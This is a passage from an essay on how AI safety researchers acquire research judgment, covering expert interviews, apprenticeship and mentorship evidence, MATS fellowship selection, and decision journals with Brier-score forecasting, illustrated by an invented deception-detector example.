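The two studies that tested only medical students found no benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience before they can use what experts say about their decisions. If that holds for research, interview records would help someone who has run a few experiments much more than someone choosing a first project.

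Surgery is also an easier case than research because surgeons largely agree on how an operation should go. Every study that reported its method in detail interviewed more than one expert and then settled on an agreed version. Doing this with safety researchers could remove the most valuable material, such as one person's unpopular reason for distrusting a widely accepted result. It seems better to record each researcher separately and keep the disagreements.

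### The deception detector as a worked example

In the invented example, a detector of deceptive answers scored 96%, a senior researcher asked for a test on honest mistakes, and the score fell to 58%. Suppose an interviewer talks to the researcher a few weeks later.

In the researcher's short first account, a junior colleague presented the score at a meeting, it looked too high, and the researcher suggested the test. When the interviewer repeats this back, the researcher hesitates and corrects it. The researcher had been scrolling through the data before the slide with the score came up, and had already started to worry. The interviewer therefore marks the scrolling, rather than the high score, as the turning point.

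The interviewer asks what was on the screen, and the researcher remembers a page of honest answers, all of them correct. When the interviewer asks whether that brought anything to mind, the researcher mentions two earlier detectors that had turned out to detect false answers rather than deception. The researcher had also considered answer length, but the honest and deceptive answers looked about equally long. The researcher thinks a novice would have repeated the test on a fresh sample of the same kind of data and got 96% again.

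Then the interviewer changes the facts. If some of the honest answers had been wrong, the researcher would have let the write-up go ahead. If the junior colleague had only wanted to post an internal note, the researcher would have asked for a warning in the text and saved the week. The notes from this interview might look like this:

| Decision | What a novice might do | What the researcher noticed | What would have changed the choice |
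|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to trust the score | Repeat the test on similar data | Every honest answer was also true | Some honest answers that were wrong |
| Which confound to test first | Start with whichever is easiest to measure | Two earlier detectors had failed this way | Deceptive answers that were clearly longer |
| Whether to spend a week on it | Skip it, or try to test everything | "It felt worth it" | An internal note in place of a paper |

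This is much more useful than "check for confounds". A newcomer could apply it to a different detector by reading the honest examples before looking at the score and asking whether they differ from the deceptive ones in anything besides honesty.

But the third row is nearly empty. The researcher can say that a paper justified a week and a note did not, but not why the paper justified a week rather than a month. Nor can they say why those two old detectors came to mind out of all the failures they have seen. More prompting might produce an answer, but the researcher may offer it only to be helpful.

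The researcher also knows how the decision turned out. Had the detector passed the new test, they might now remember the page of honest answers as a passing worry, or not at all. An interviewer who asks for memorable decisions will mostly hear about suspicions that proved right, and a newcomer who studies these will learn to be suspicious without learning when to accept a result. So the interviewer should also ask about a time when the researcher insisted on a test, spent a week on it and found no problem.

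An interview cannot establish whether the page of honest answers prompted the suspicion. That would require comparing the researcher's explanation with what they do in new cases, as experimenters have done with expert tutors.

### What safety researchers have written down

Nobody seems to have published critical decision interviews with AI safety researchers. The closest is probably Chi Nguyen's *How to do conceptual research* (2024), an interview with Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory. Conceptual research relies on argument more than experiment, so researchers get little feedback. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld* page, he now works at Redwood Research on how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify.

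Nguyen asked how Oesterheld arrived at particular ideas, including surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI so that anyone who threatens it will target that goal instead of what its owners care about. Over two years, Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work on bargaining between powerful AI systems. Much of that time went into narrow projects, such as one on how moral advocacy in China might affect later bargaining problems. He also thought about bargaining in general on most days, often going over the same arguments. The idea of surrogate goals came while he was going over them again in a conversation and asked whether the change to the AI could be made harmless to the other side.

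Oesterheld went over the same argument for months. He thinks such loops are normal, that most lead nowhere, and that he would have missed this idea if he had refused to go round again. His account is useful because it goes against the obvious advice to move on. He also warns against narrow technical work with no visible connection to anything important. A reader learns that repetition can be productive, but not how to recognise a loop that deserves another month. The interviewer could have used the third and fourth sweeps to ask, for example, which loops he abandoned and what made them feel different.

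The account of Oesterheld's second idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, shows how little an expert may have to report. The idea is that, in a big enough universe, an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents far away will cooperate too, which may give it a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld had the idea within about a day of a call about related topics, and it seems so obvious to him that he can hardly imagine not having it. He guesses that he happened to have the right set of ideas in mind at once, which Nguyen rightly records as a hypothesis.

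Oesterheld could describe more of the steps that led him to decision auctions, a mechanism that might help in building agents that reason in a particular way. He began with a concrete question, guessed that economists who study prediction markets had met a similar one, and found a paper whose method relied on randomisation, which would not work for his purpose. He kept its mathematical framework and changed the method. Nguyen describes these steps as highly idealised, but someone could still imitate borrowing a framework from a paper whose solution doesn't fit their problem.

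All three are success stories, and Nguyen interviewed him years after some of the events. The interview still preserves more judgment than most of what the field has published, because it focuses on actual events.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews that FAR AI, a safety research organisation, conducted with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean started from the view that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. FAR AI asked the experts what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, which research would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the safety community had made. McLean avoided technical detail.

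The answers are a useful record of opinion at the time. For instance, seven people expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of that period, with improvements, and four expected something quite different. But the answers reveal little about how any of these people chose a project or came to distrust a result. The question about mistakes comes closest, but people answered it by criticizing the community for insularity, overly theoretical arguments and too little independent thought, and nobody had to describe a bad decision of their own. McLean could have learned more about judgment by asking each person about the last project they had abandoned and what they saw in the week they gave it up.

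Researchers have also written advice. Neel Nanda says in *How I think about my research process* that research taste includes noticing whether an anomaly is interesting or boring, and designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses. Ethan Perez, who has led safety research at Anthropic, published *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* and *How I select alignment research projects* in 2024. The first is largely about getting informative results quickly. The second is an interview about how Perez chooses projects, including when to start from a known problem and when to start from something odd in a model's behaviour.

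This advice is more specific than "work on important problems" and probably saves newcomers a good deal of time. To follow it, though, they still have to recognise the interesting anomaly or the informative experiment, which the junior researcher in the detector example failed to do. Authors could partly fix this with little effort by describing, beside each piece of advice, one occasion when following it helped and another when it would have been a mistake.

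Eliezer Yudkowsky has expressed much stronger doubts about what reading can do. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone by default. Near the end, he states that reading the list cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch." As evidence, he points out that nobody else had written such a list, although the field had had years to do so.

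The evidence is weak, because people who did not write such a list may have had different views about what is worth writing. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that others had not thought such a document a priority, and that a technical report from his own group described at least ten difficulties of the same kind and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list.

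The underlying claim is more plausible, since recognising a good objection is easier than thinking of one. It can also be tested. Researchers with similar experience could read either *AGI Ruin* or something unrelated, then look for flaws in a safety proposal that none of them had seen. If the *AGI Ruin* readers found more of the flaws that are not on its list, that would count against Yudkowsky. The surgical trials give some reason to expect that reading what experts reveal would help, but those trainees were learning an operation that somebody already knew how to perform.

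## Learning judgment by working with a senior researcher

Apprentices learn by doing real work beside an expert, who demonstrates and corrects. They can watch the expert make decisions that an interviewer would hear about only weeks later. Most scientists already train this way as doctoral students, and it may be the only way to pass on the parts of judgment that experts cannot report even under good questioning. However, it takes a great deal of senior researchers' time, which the safety field is short of.

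### How an apprentice learns what nobody explains

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger compared apprentices in several trades and argued that newcomers learn mainly by taking part in a community's real work. Newcomers start with small tasks where mistakes do little harm and gradually take on more central ones. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, began with hems and buttons on nearly finished clothes, then learned to sew the pieces together, and only later cut the cloth. A mistake in cutting ruins the material, but by then they knew what a good cut had to produce.

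Apprentices can work near experts without learning much from them. Lave and Wenger also discuss apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, some of whom worked at a wrapping machine from which they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat. These apprentices were useful to the shop but learned little of the trade.

Research is also harder to learn by watching than tailoring, because an apprentice can see cloth being cut but can't see a researcher suspect a confound. Allan Collins (a cognitive scientist, not the sociologist Harry Collins), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman addressed this in 1989 with a method they called cognitive apprenticeship. The expert first does the task while thinking aloud. The learner then tries it while the expert watches, comments and helps with the hardest parts, gradually withdrawing that help. Learners also explain their own reasoning, compare it with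 the expert's, and eventually choose their own problems.

The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited students to bring him difficult problems and tried to solve them in front of the class. Students saw his false starts and when he gave up on an approach, which a prepared solution would have hidden. In another method, weak readers took turns with a teacher at questioning and summarising a text. In a small pilot study, their comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% over about 20 sessions. But nobody can check a choice of research problem within minutes, as a teacher can check a reader's answer.

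In the invented example of the deception detector, the senior researcher scrolled through the data before looking at the 96% score, but remembered doing so only when an interviewer pressed. An apprentice sitting alongside would have seen it. On the next detector, the apprentice might start by measuring the length of the answers, and the senior researcher could immediately ask why they started there. Both are looking at the same data, so the apprentice knows what the question refers to. After several detectors, the apprentice chooses the test and the senior researcher only reviews the choice.

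Working with a senior researcher might fill the nearly empty row in the interview notes about why the test was worth a week. An apprentice who sees twenty such decisions, including refusals to run a test, could develop a sense of the threshold for running one, even if neither of them can state it. This hope is reasonable and fits Harry Collins's finding that laser builders had to visit a working laboratory, but nobody has tested it on safety researchers.

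### Do good mentors produce good scientists?

Successful scientists tend to have had successful mentors. This could be because students learn judgment from their mentors, or because successful mentors attract students who would have done well with any mentor.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the two by comparing mentors who looked alike when their students chose them. They used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and put mentors into groups of six with similar records on 11 measures, such as citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize, and they followed the students who had graduated before the prize.

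Students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes as students of the other mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. Adjusting for other factors, including the student's citations and coauthors, reduced the ratios to 2.1 and 1.4. The adjusted ratios could be too low, since good mentoring may be one reason a student gets cited.

The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests similar talent. But for about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations, 28 a year against 37 for the other group. Ma and colleagues think this makes their comparison conservative. It could also mean that the groups differed from the start, for instance if future prizewinners attracted students willing to work on slow, risky problems. Prizes are also an awkward measure of judgment,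 because a prizewinner may know the people who award the next prize, and some mentors may win partly because of their students' work.

Another of their findings is harder to explain by connections. Students did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were nearly four-fifths lower for students who wrote all their papers with their mentor than for students who wrote none with their mentor. If mentors mainly passed on a fashionable topic, one would expect the opposite. The successful students seem instead to have learned something they could use on new problems, although able students may simply be more independent.

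Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, had a much better way to rule out selection, because the Nazi regime removed the professors. In 1933 and 1934 it dismissed about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, nearly all for being Jewish or for their politics. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors' papers accounted for almost half of the citations. Most emigrated quickly and could no longer supervise their students.

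Waldinger compared the careers of 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, in departments that the dismissals affected to different degrees. He measured a department's quality by how often other mathematicians cited its professors' papers. A rise of one standard deviation in quality had these effects:

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
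|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |

These large effects are good evidence that students benefit from the senior people around them, and that selection doesn't fully explain the students' success. They don't show that the students acquired judgment. A student whose professors had fled also lost those professors' recommendations, contacts and knowledge of which problems were open. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the dismissals to look at established professors and found that the quality of their coauthors affected their output but the quality of their local colleagues did not. Waldinger's explanation for the difference is that young researchers depend on their own department because they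 don't yet have a network outside it. That dependence could involve both teaching and introductions.

One mentor may also not be enough. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one, and trainees who combined both mentors' ideas were more likely to succeed. This is again a correlation, but it is a reason to have safety apprentices work with a second senior researcher who disagrees with the first.

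### Two apprenticeships in AI safety

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took on an apprentice in 2021, partly to test his ideas about how to train people for this kind of work. He says some of what a mentor teaches can also be learned elsewhere, such as from a textbook or by running a project alone, but a mentor speeds up the learning by noticing mistakes as they happen. He recommends explaining the general pattern behind each mistake and letting the apprentice struggle for a while, but not too long, so that they learn to notice mistakes themselves.

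The other kind consists of things the mentor does without noticing or cannot explain, and the apprentice learns these mainly from demonstration. The two take turns at the same task. Even if neither can say what the mentor does differently, Wentworth hopes the apprentice will pick it up, at least well enough to mimic it. But the apprentice may mimic the wrong thing, like the laser builders who copied a short wire without knowing that its length mattered. Observing one apprentice, with no one to compare them with, cannot show how often this happens.

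*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes an apprenticeship that went much worse. (Bird Concept and Raemon are LessWrong user names.) From September 2022, Kwa worked in a small team at MIRI, loosely mentored by Nate Soares. The team hoped to learn Soares's way of thinking about how very capable AI systems would reason. Kwa was underwhelmed by what they produced in a year.

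Soares did not tell them most of his detailed models of the problem because he feared they would speed up the development of more capable AI. He thought that a team good enough to succeed could do so without the models, and that success was too unlikely to justify the risk of sharing them. So the apprentices had to choose problems without seeing much of what their mentor used to choose them. Peter Barnett, another member, thought the team often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

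The meeting schedule also delayed correction. Soares met the team for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Assuming five-day weeks, that averages more than three hours a week, which is generous for a fellowship, but an apprentice who went wrong in the second week might not hear about it until the sixth. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares said would be harder on him.

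Kwa describes Soares's method as finding two intuitions that conflict, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it isn't, and then working through concrete cases until the conflict goes away. Kwa got better at working through the cases but never learned to find a good pair of intuitions, which is the step that most resembles research taste. Kwa also thinks people learn a skill best on problems they can solve at least half the time, and the team's problems were far harder than that.

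His teammates remembered it differently. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. He especially valued the last few months, when Soares pointed out where the team's research was going wrong. Vivek Hebbar was still working on a direction he says he would not have found without Soares. Barnett was disappointed with the results but could now predict how Soares would criticise a proposal. This is a real gain, although predicting a mentor's objections is different from knowing whether they are right.

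Soares replied that he had been reluctant from the start to give the project much personal attention, and that Hebbar had suggested settling for occasional attention. So this was a poor trial of apprenticeship as Lave and Wenger or Allan Collins and his colleagues describe it. But it suggests that secrecy can keep a senior researcher's judgment even from people inside the group, and that feedback helps most while the apprentice is still working on the problem.

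### MATS and its test of research taste

Most structured apprenticeship in the safety field now happens in fellowships, and MATS runs one of the largest. Its *Summer 2026* programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, more than any before it. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the cohort that finished on 4 December spent ten weeks on research projects, and fellows could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS says about three-quarters continue.

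MATS staff doubt that ten weeks can teach very much. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) draws on 31 interviews with people across the field and concludes that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, so choosing the right people matters a great deal. MATS staff would rather take applicants who are 90% of the way there than train a fast learner from scratch. This is sensible for a short programme, but it makes the later success of MATS fellows weak evidence that their mentors taught them anything.

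To help with selection, MATS gave some applicants for summer 2026 a test in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account of the following round, describes a research-taste test that took about an hour and a half and was hard to prepare for. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports the results of the summer test. It is one of a set of unsigned analyses generated in May 2026 and published outside MATS's own website. Whoever made them had detailed internal data from MATS, but MATS may not endorse the conclusions.

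Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and the analysis compares these rankings with the scores of 393 people who took the test. In pairs of one applicant whom at least one mentor ranked and one whom nobody ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. MATS's main score, which combines research skills, technical ability and soft skills, did about equally well at 62%. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade.

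The two scores were almost unrelated, so the taste test seems to measure something that the main score misses. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that combining them raised the 62% to about 67%, but the uncertainty range barely included zero improvement.

These figures show only that the test agrees somewhat with what mentors want before they have worked with anyone. Nobody had yet rated how the tested fellows performed, and high scores may not predict good performance. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three previous cohorts, applicants with higher scores on an earlier coding test were clearly more likely to get in, but the scores had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings. Part of the reason may be that few low scorers got in, so mentors had few weak coders to rate. *What application features predict mentor-eval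 scores?* reports that all the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Even these figures are probably too high, because each calculation included fewer than 70 fellows.

MATS also flagged 24 test-takers for misusing AI tools. They averaged 64.2 points, while applicants in the top grade averaged 64.4. In the summer of 2026, answers written with AI help could therefore score about as high as the best human answers, so an unsupervised written test is a poor way to judge an applicant's taste.

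Comparing the later work of applicants who barely got in with that of applicants who barely missed out would be a fairer test of what the fellowship teaches. Applications predict performance so poorly that the two groups should be very similar at the start. No safety fellowship appears to have published such a comparison. MATS already has the application scores, and people's jobs and publications are largely public, so it would take little effort.

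### How many researchers apprenticeship can train

Suppose the field has *M* mentors, each with *a* apprentices at a time. Apprentices take *T* years to become independent, and a share *s* of them stay in safety research. The field then gains *M* × *a* × *s* ÷ *T* independent researchers a year.

If 100 mentors each take two apprentices, apprentices need three years to become independent, and 60% of them stay, apprenticeship produces 100 × 2 × 0.6 ÷ 3 = 40 independent researchers a year. The figure of 100 mentors matches the MATS summer cohort. The other figures are guesses, though three years is consistent with what MATS's interviewees said about how long the skills take to learn.

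Counting fellows instead, three cohorts a year the size of the summer one, which had 1.2 fellows per mentor, would produce 360 former fellows, nine times as many. But a fellow who meets a mentor for one hour a week, through a 12-week programme and a year's extension, gets 64 hours of the mentor's time, or less than two working weeks. Most of the remaining training has to happen elsewhere, before or after the fellowship.

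Giving each mentor more apprentices, the obvious remedy, may reduce the share who go on to train others. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They counted someone as surviving in academia if they trained at least one student of their own. Among people who trained in the 1990s, survival was 30–40% lower in the largest quarter of groups than in the smallest. Survivors from large groups had more students and more citations than survivors from small ones. This could be because large groups train people better, or just because they filter out more people.

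The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. In the second row, the number of apprentices doubles and the share who stay falls by 35%, the middle of that range.

| Scenario | Apprentices per mentor | Years to independence | Share who stay | New independent researchers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2 | 3 | 60% | 40 |
| Larger groups | 4 | 3 | 39% | 52 |
| Faster learning | 2 | 2 | 60% | 60 |
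| Slower learning | 2 | 4 | 60% | 30 |

Doubling the number of apprentices produces only 30% more researchers and raises the number of people leaving the field each year from roughly 27 to 81. Getting people to independence a year sooner produces more researchers, and fewer people leave. This makes quick feedback valuable, and would justify giving research managers the parts of mentoring that don't need a senior researcher's judgment.

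The number of mentors also changes. If half of new independent researchers eventually become mentors and a tenth of existing mentors stop each year, the field gains 20 mentors and loses 10 under the starting assumptions. If independence took six years instead of three, the field would gain only 10 and the number of mentors would stop growing. Larger groups may also slow this growth. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) found that among academic mathematicians, students of mentors who had trained few people went on to train 37% more students than expected.

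The arithmetic assumes that all mentors are equally good and that all independent researchers have acquired judgment, but a mentor with poor taste might pass it on.

### When AI does the junior tasks

The tasks that apprentices start with are also the easiest for AI systems to take over. Yams and colleagues wrote that experimental researchers develop taste by running many experiments while discussing them with the rest of the field. In 2024 most organisations wanted to hire people good at this. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected researchers who create new directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. According to yams and colleagues, researchers who create new directions take the longest to train and produce the least during that time.

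Cleaning data, rerunning a baseline and reading through a model's answers are dull tasks, but like the tailors' hems and buttons, they show an apprentice what the material looks like. In the detector example, someone cleaning the data by hand would have had a good chance of noticing that every honest answer was also true. If an AI system cleans the data and returns a summary, the junior researcher may see only the 96% figure.

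AI agents could also give mentors less reason to take apprentices. An apprentice's work partly compensates the mentor for teaching. A mentor who spends two hours a week with a full-time fellow gets about 38 more hours of work on a project they care about. If AI agents can do the same work sooner, someone would have to pay mentors to teach. MATS already pays fellows' stipends, but those don't compensate mentors for their time.

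On the other hand, some junior work is like running the butchers' wrapping machine, useful to the laboratory but of little value to the person doing it. If AI builds the software, an apprentice could choose and interpret five experiments in a month instead of one. Feedback on taste is normally scarce, so this could speed up learning considerably. But apprentices would also have to make decisions from the beginning, when they are least able to tell whether the AI has done the work badly. The junior engineers who accepted poor AI-written code had this problem.

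Which effect is larger probably depends on whether apprentices still look at the raw material. A mentor could ask them to read a hundred of the detector's examples themselves, say which test they would run first, and only then let an AI system run it. A fellowship such as MATS could test this by randomly assigning fellows to do their first few experiments by hand or with AI agents. Three months later, it could give everyone the same unpublished results, some with known flaws, to examine without AI help. If the group that used agents found as many flaws, doing the junior tasks by hand was not teaching the judgment people think it does.

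## Writing decisions down before the outcome is known

A senior researcher with no apprentice or interviewer can still leave a record by writing decisions down while making them. A decision journal is a dated log of choices, reasons and predictions, written before the results are known. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* recommends saving it for consequential decisions that give the writer pause, because logging everything becomes tedious.

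Researchers already write documents that record some of this. Their lab notebooks record what they did and what happened, but rarely which experiments they decided against. Researchers who preregister a study fix the research question and analysis plan before seeing the results, but they seldom explain why the study was worth doing. They may explain that in a memoir, but by then they know how everything turned out.

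In the invented detector example, the notebook would contain the scores of 96% and 58%, and a preregistration might contain the size of the new test set. The journal would contain the researcher's reason for testing honest mistakes before answer length, written before they knew the result.

### Why memory is a poor substitute

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible results of President Nixon's visit to China or to the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trips, the students were unexpectedly asked to recall their estimates. After two weeks, 67% of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, the figure was 84%. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

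Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how strongly one had expected it. It makes learning harder. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance and, after it happens, remembers saying 50% won't realise how badly they judged the situation, and will be surprised again.

Knowing the outcome changes which reasons people find important, as well as the probabilities they give. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave people a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning. People told that the British had won put the chance at 57%, although Fischhoff had asked them to judge only from the description. They also gave more weight to the caution British officers had learned after early defeats than people told that the Gurkhas had won did. In a further experiment,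 people could not set the outcome aside even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

The effect has not always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One, with 890 participants, found a clear bias, and the other two found none.

Making a prediction also doesn't seem to protect people's memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth found about as much bias among students who had written down estimates as among students who had to reconstruct what they would have said. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues asked 351 scientists presenting conference posters how expected their results had been. Scientists who had preregistered their studies answered much like those who hadn't. Self-reported surprise may be a poor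 measure of bias, but both findings suggest that a journal helps only if its owner rereads it.

### What to put in an entry

Published templates mostly agree. Farnam Street (2022) asks for the alternatives that the writer seriously considered and rejected, the range of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a review after six months. Product on Purpose's *Decision Journal* adds the assumptions that would change the decision if they turned out to be wrong. The senior researcher's entry on the detector might look like this:

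| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 3 March: what to do about the 96% score before the paper |
| Options considered | Write it up now; repeat the test on similar data; check answer length; test on honest mistakes |
| Choice | Spend one week on honest mistakes |
| Reasons | Every honest answer in the data is also true; two earlier detectors failed this way; answer lengths look similar |
| Forecast for the new score | Below 75%: 80% likely; from 75% to 90%: 15%; above 90%: 5% |
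| What would change the choice | Wrong answers among the honest ones; an internal note in place of a paper; a test that takes more than six weeks |
| Review | 10 March: the new score. 3 September: any problem that nobody listed? |

The researcher might take the 80% from *leogao's Shortform*, where leogao's rule of thumb is to treat a shocking result in one's own experiment as 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise. Nobody seems to have measured how often such results are bugs, and a confound isn't quite a bug, so the researcher should adjust the figure as they record more outcomes in the journal.

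The entry also helps explain why the test deserved a week, a question the interview left nearly unanswered. Suppose the researcher thinks a wrong paper would waste eight weeks of people's time. If there is an 80% chance that the result is wrong, the test saves 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 weeks on average, so it is worth doing even if it takes about six weeks. A one-week test would stop being worthwhile if the chance of a problem fell below one in eight. A wrong internal note might waste only a day, which doesn't justify a week of testing at any probability. These estimates assume that the test would catch the problem and that nobody else would. The researcher's feeling that the test was worth it may have come from something else, but other people can at least dispute these numbers.

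### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, each forecast scores (*f* − *o*)². A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses an older version that also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large for yes-or-no questions.

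Forecasters get the best expected score by writing down the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but writes *f* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

Here are five invented forecasts that a result will hold up under further testing:

| Result | Forecast | Held up? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of deceptive answers | 20% | No | 0.04 |
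| Large gain in honesty from a tiny training change | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Published finding, repeated on a newer model | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Cheaper monitor that works as well as the old one | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Detector trained in English, used in Hindi | 80% | No | 0.64 |

The gaps add up to 0.80, so the Brier score is 0.80 ÷ 5 = 0.16.

Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts. Calibration measures how closely the forecasts match how often results hold up. Neither of the two results forecast at 20% held up, and two of the three forecast at 80% did, so calibration is [2 × (0.2 − 0)² + 3 × (0.8 − 2/3)²] ÷ 5 = 0.027, where lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate results that hold up from those that don't. Overall, 40% held up, so resolution is [2 × (0 − 0.4)² + 3 × (2/3 − 0.4)²] ÷ 5 = 0.107, where higher is better. Variability depends only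 on the questions and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The Brier score is calibration minus resolution plus variability, or 0.027 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.16.

Resolution is closer to research judgment than calibration is. Someone who answered 40% to all five questions would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but would be no help in choosing a project. Someone who gave 60% to the two results that held up and 50% to the rest would score only slightly better, at 0.214, but would have ranked both of those results above the three that failed. A group that looked only at Brier scores could overlook the person whose advice would help it most.

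Five forecasts are too few to prove much, though. If one of the two successes had failed, the score would have risen from 0.16 to 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. About one person in five would get at least four of the five right by tossing a coin.

Good forecasters can also be unlucky. In late 2011, the best forecasters in the study by Mellers and colleagues thought a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year was unlikely, but then a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. On that question, trained teams scored worse than untrained people working alone.

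*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) used more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people, or about 200 each. A researcher who forecasts only large decisions would take decades to make that many. Even checking one level of confidence takes about 30 forecasts. With that many at 80%, a success rate of 65% is two standard errors too low. At one forecast a month, a third of them at 80%, collecting 30 takes seven and a half years. It seems better to also forecast the results of each week's experiments, which involve smaller decisions but come up far more often.

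### Does keeping score improve judgment?

The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The more effective training took about 45 minutes and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. In the first year, forecasts made in a question's final week averaged 0.31 for untrained people working alone and 0.19 for trained teams, on the scale from 0 to 2.

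The top 2% from the first year then worked together in elite teams. They scored 0.07 in the second year and did not slip back towards the average, so their success was probably more than luck.

These experiments tested training and teamwork. All the volunteers could see their scores, so the experiments can't show how much the scores helped. Scores alone may not be enough, because people who returned for another year of the tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. But Mellers and colleagues point out that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who get clear and repeated feedback, are well calibrated. Short training and regular discussion of the scores will probably help more than a private journal. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a calibration game to train its staff, and anyone can play it.

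Research is a harder setting than the tournament, where questions had definite answers and stayed open for 102 days on average. "Will the detector score below 75% on honest mistakes?" also has a definite answer, but "Was the detector project worth doing?" may have no agreed answer even after five years. A researcher could ask a named colleague to judge the second question in a year, or use citations, though citations bring back the problem of fashion. I expect training to transfer to the checkable questions, but nobody has shown that it improves the choice of projects.

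### Journals that safety researchers have published

Safety researchers are familiar with the advice to write predictions down in advance, which appears in the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias*. But only one of the roughly 30 posts that the forum lists under *Research Taste* is presented as a journal. Thomas Kwa, whose apprenticeship at MIRI went badly, started *Thomas Kwa's research journal* in November 2023 to get feedback and save other researchers from repeating mistakes.

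The entries run from 13 November to 5 December. In the first, Kwa was altering KataGo, a Go-playing program, to choose the worst possible move, in order to study how it plans. The early results looked promising, but when Kwa looked at the moves, the program was simply playing in one of two corners. Kwa had spent about 14 days on this work and wished the check had come earlier. As with the deception detector, a good score had a trivial explanation that was visible in the raw output.

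The last entry describes the opposite mistake. Kwa was testing a method for finding which connections inside a model carry out a task, using a small model where the known answer had 11 connections. The method performed almost perfectly with only two. Kwa suspected a bug and spent much of a week writing tests, but two connections were enough on that benchmark. Researchers who assume that surprising results are usually bugs will sometimes lose time this way.

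The journal also records a change of mind that a later account might have left out. On 25 November, Kwa thought that finding such connections was likely to be useful, partly because it might help remove abilities from a model. Three days later, Kwa found a paper that already did more than half of this. After talking with Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, Kwa concluded that anyone who wants to remove abilities should perhaps work on that directly.

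Nobody can score the journal, however, because Kwa estimated how long tasks would take but gave almost no probabilities. If Kwa had begun the Go project by writing down the chance that the program would do something trivial, and what evidence would show this, the check might have come sooner.

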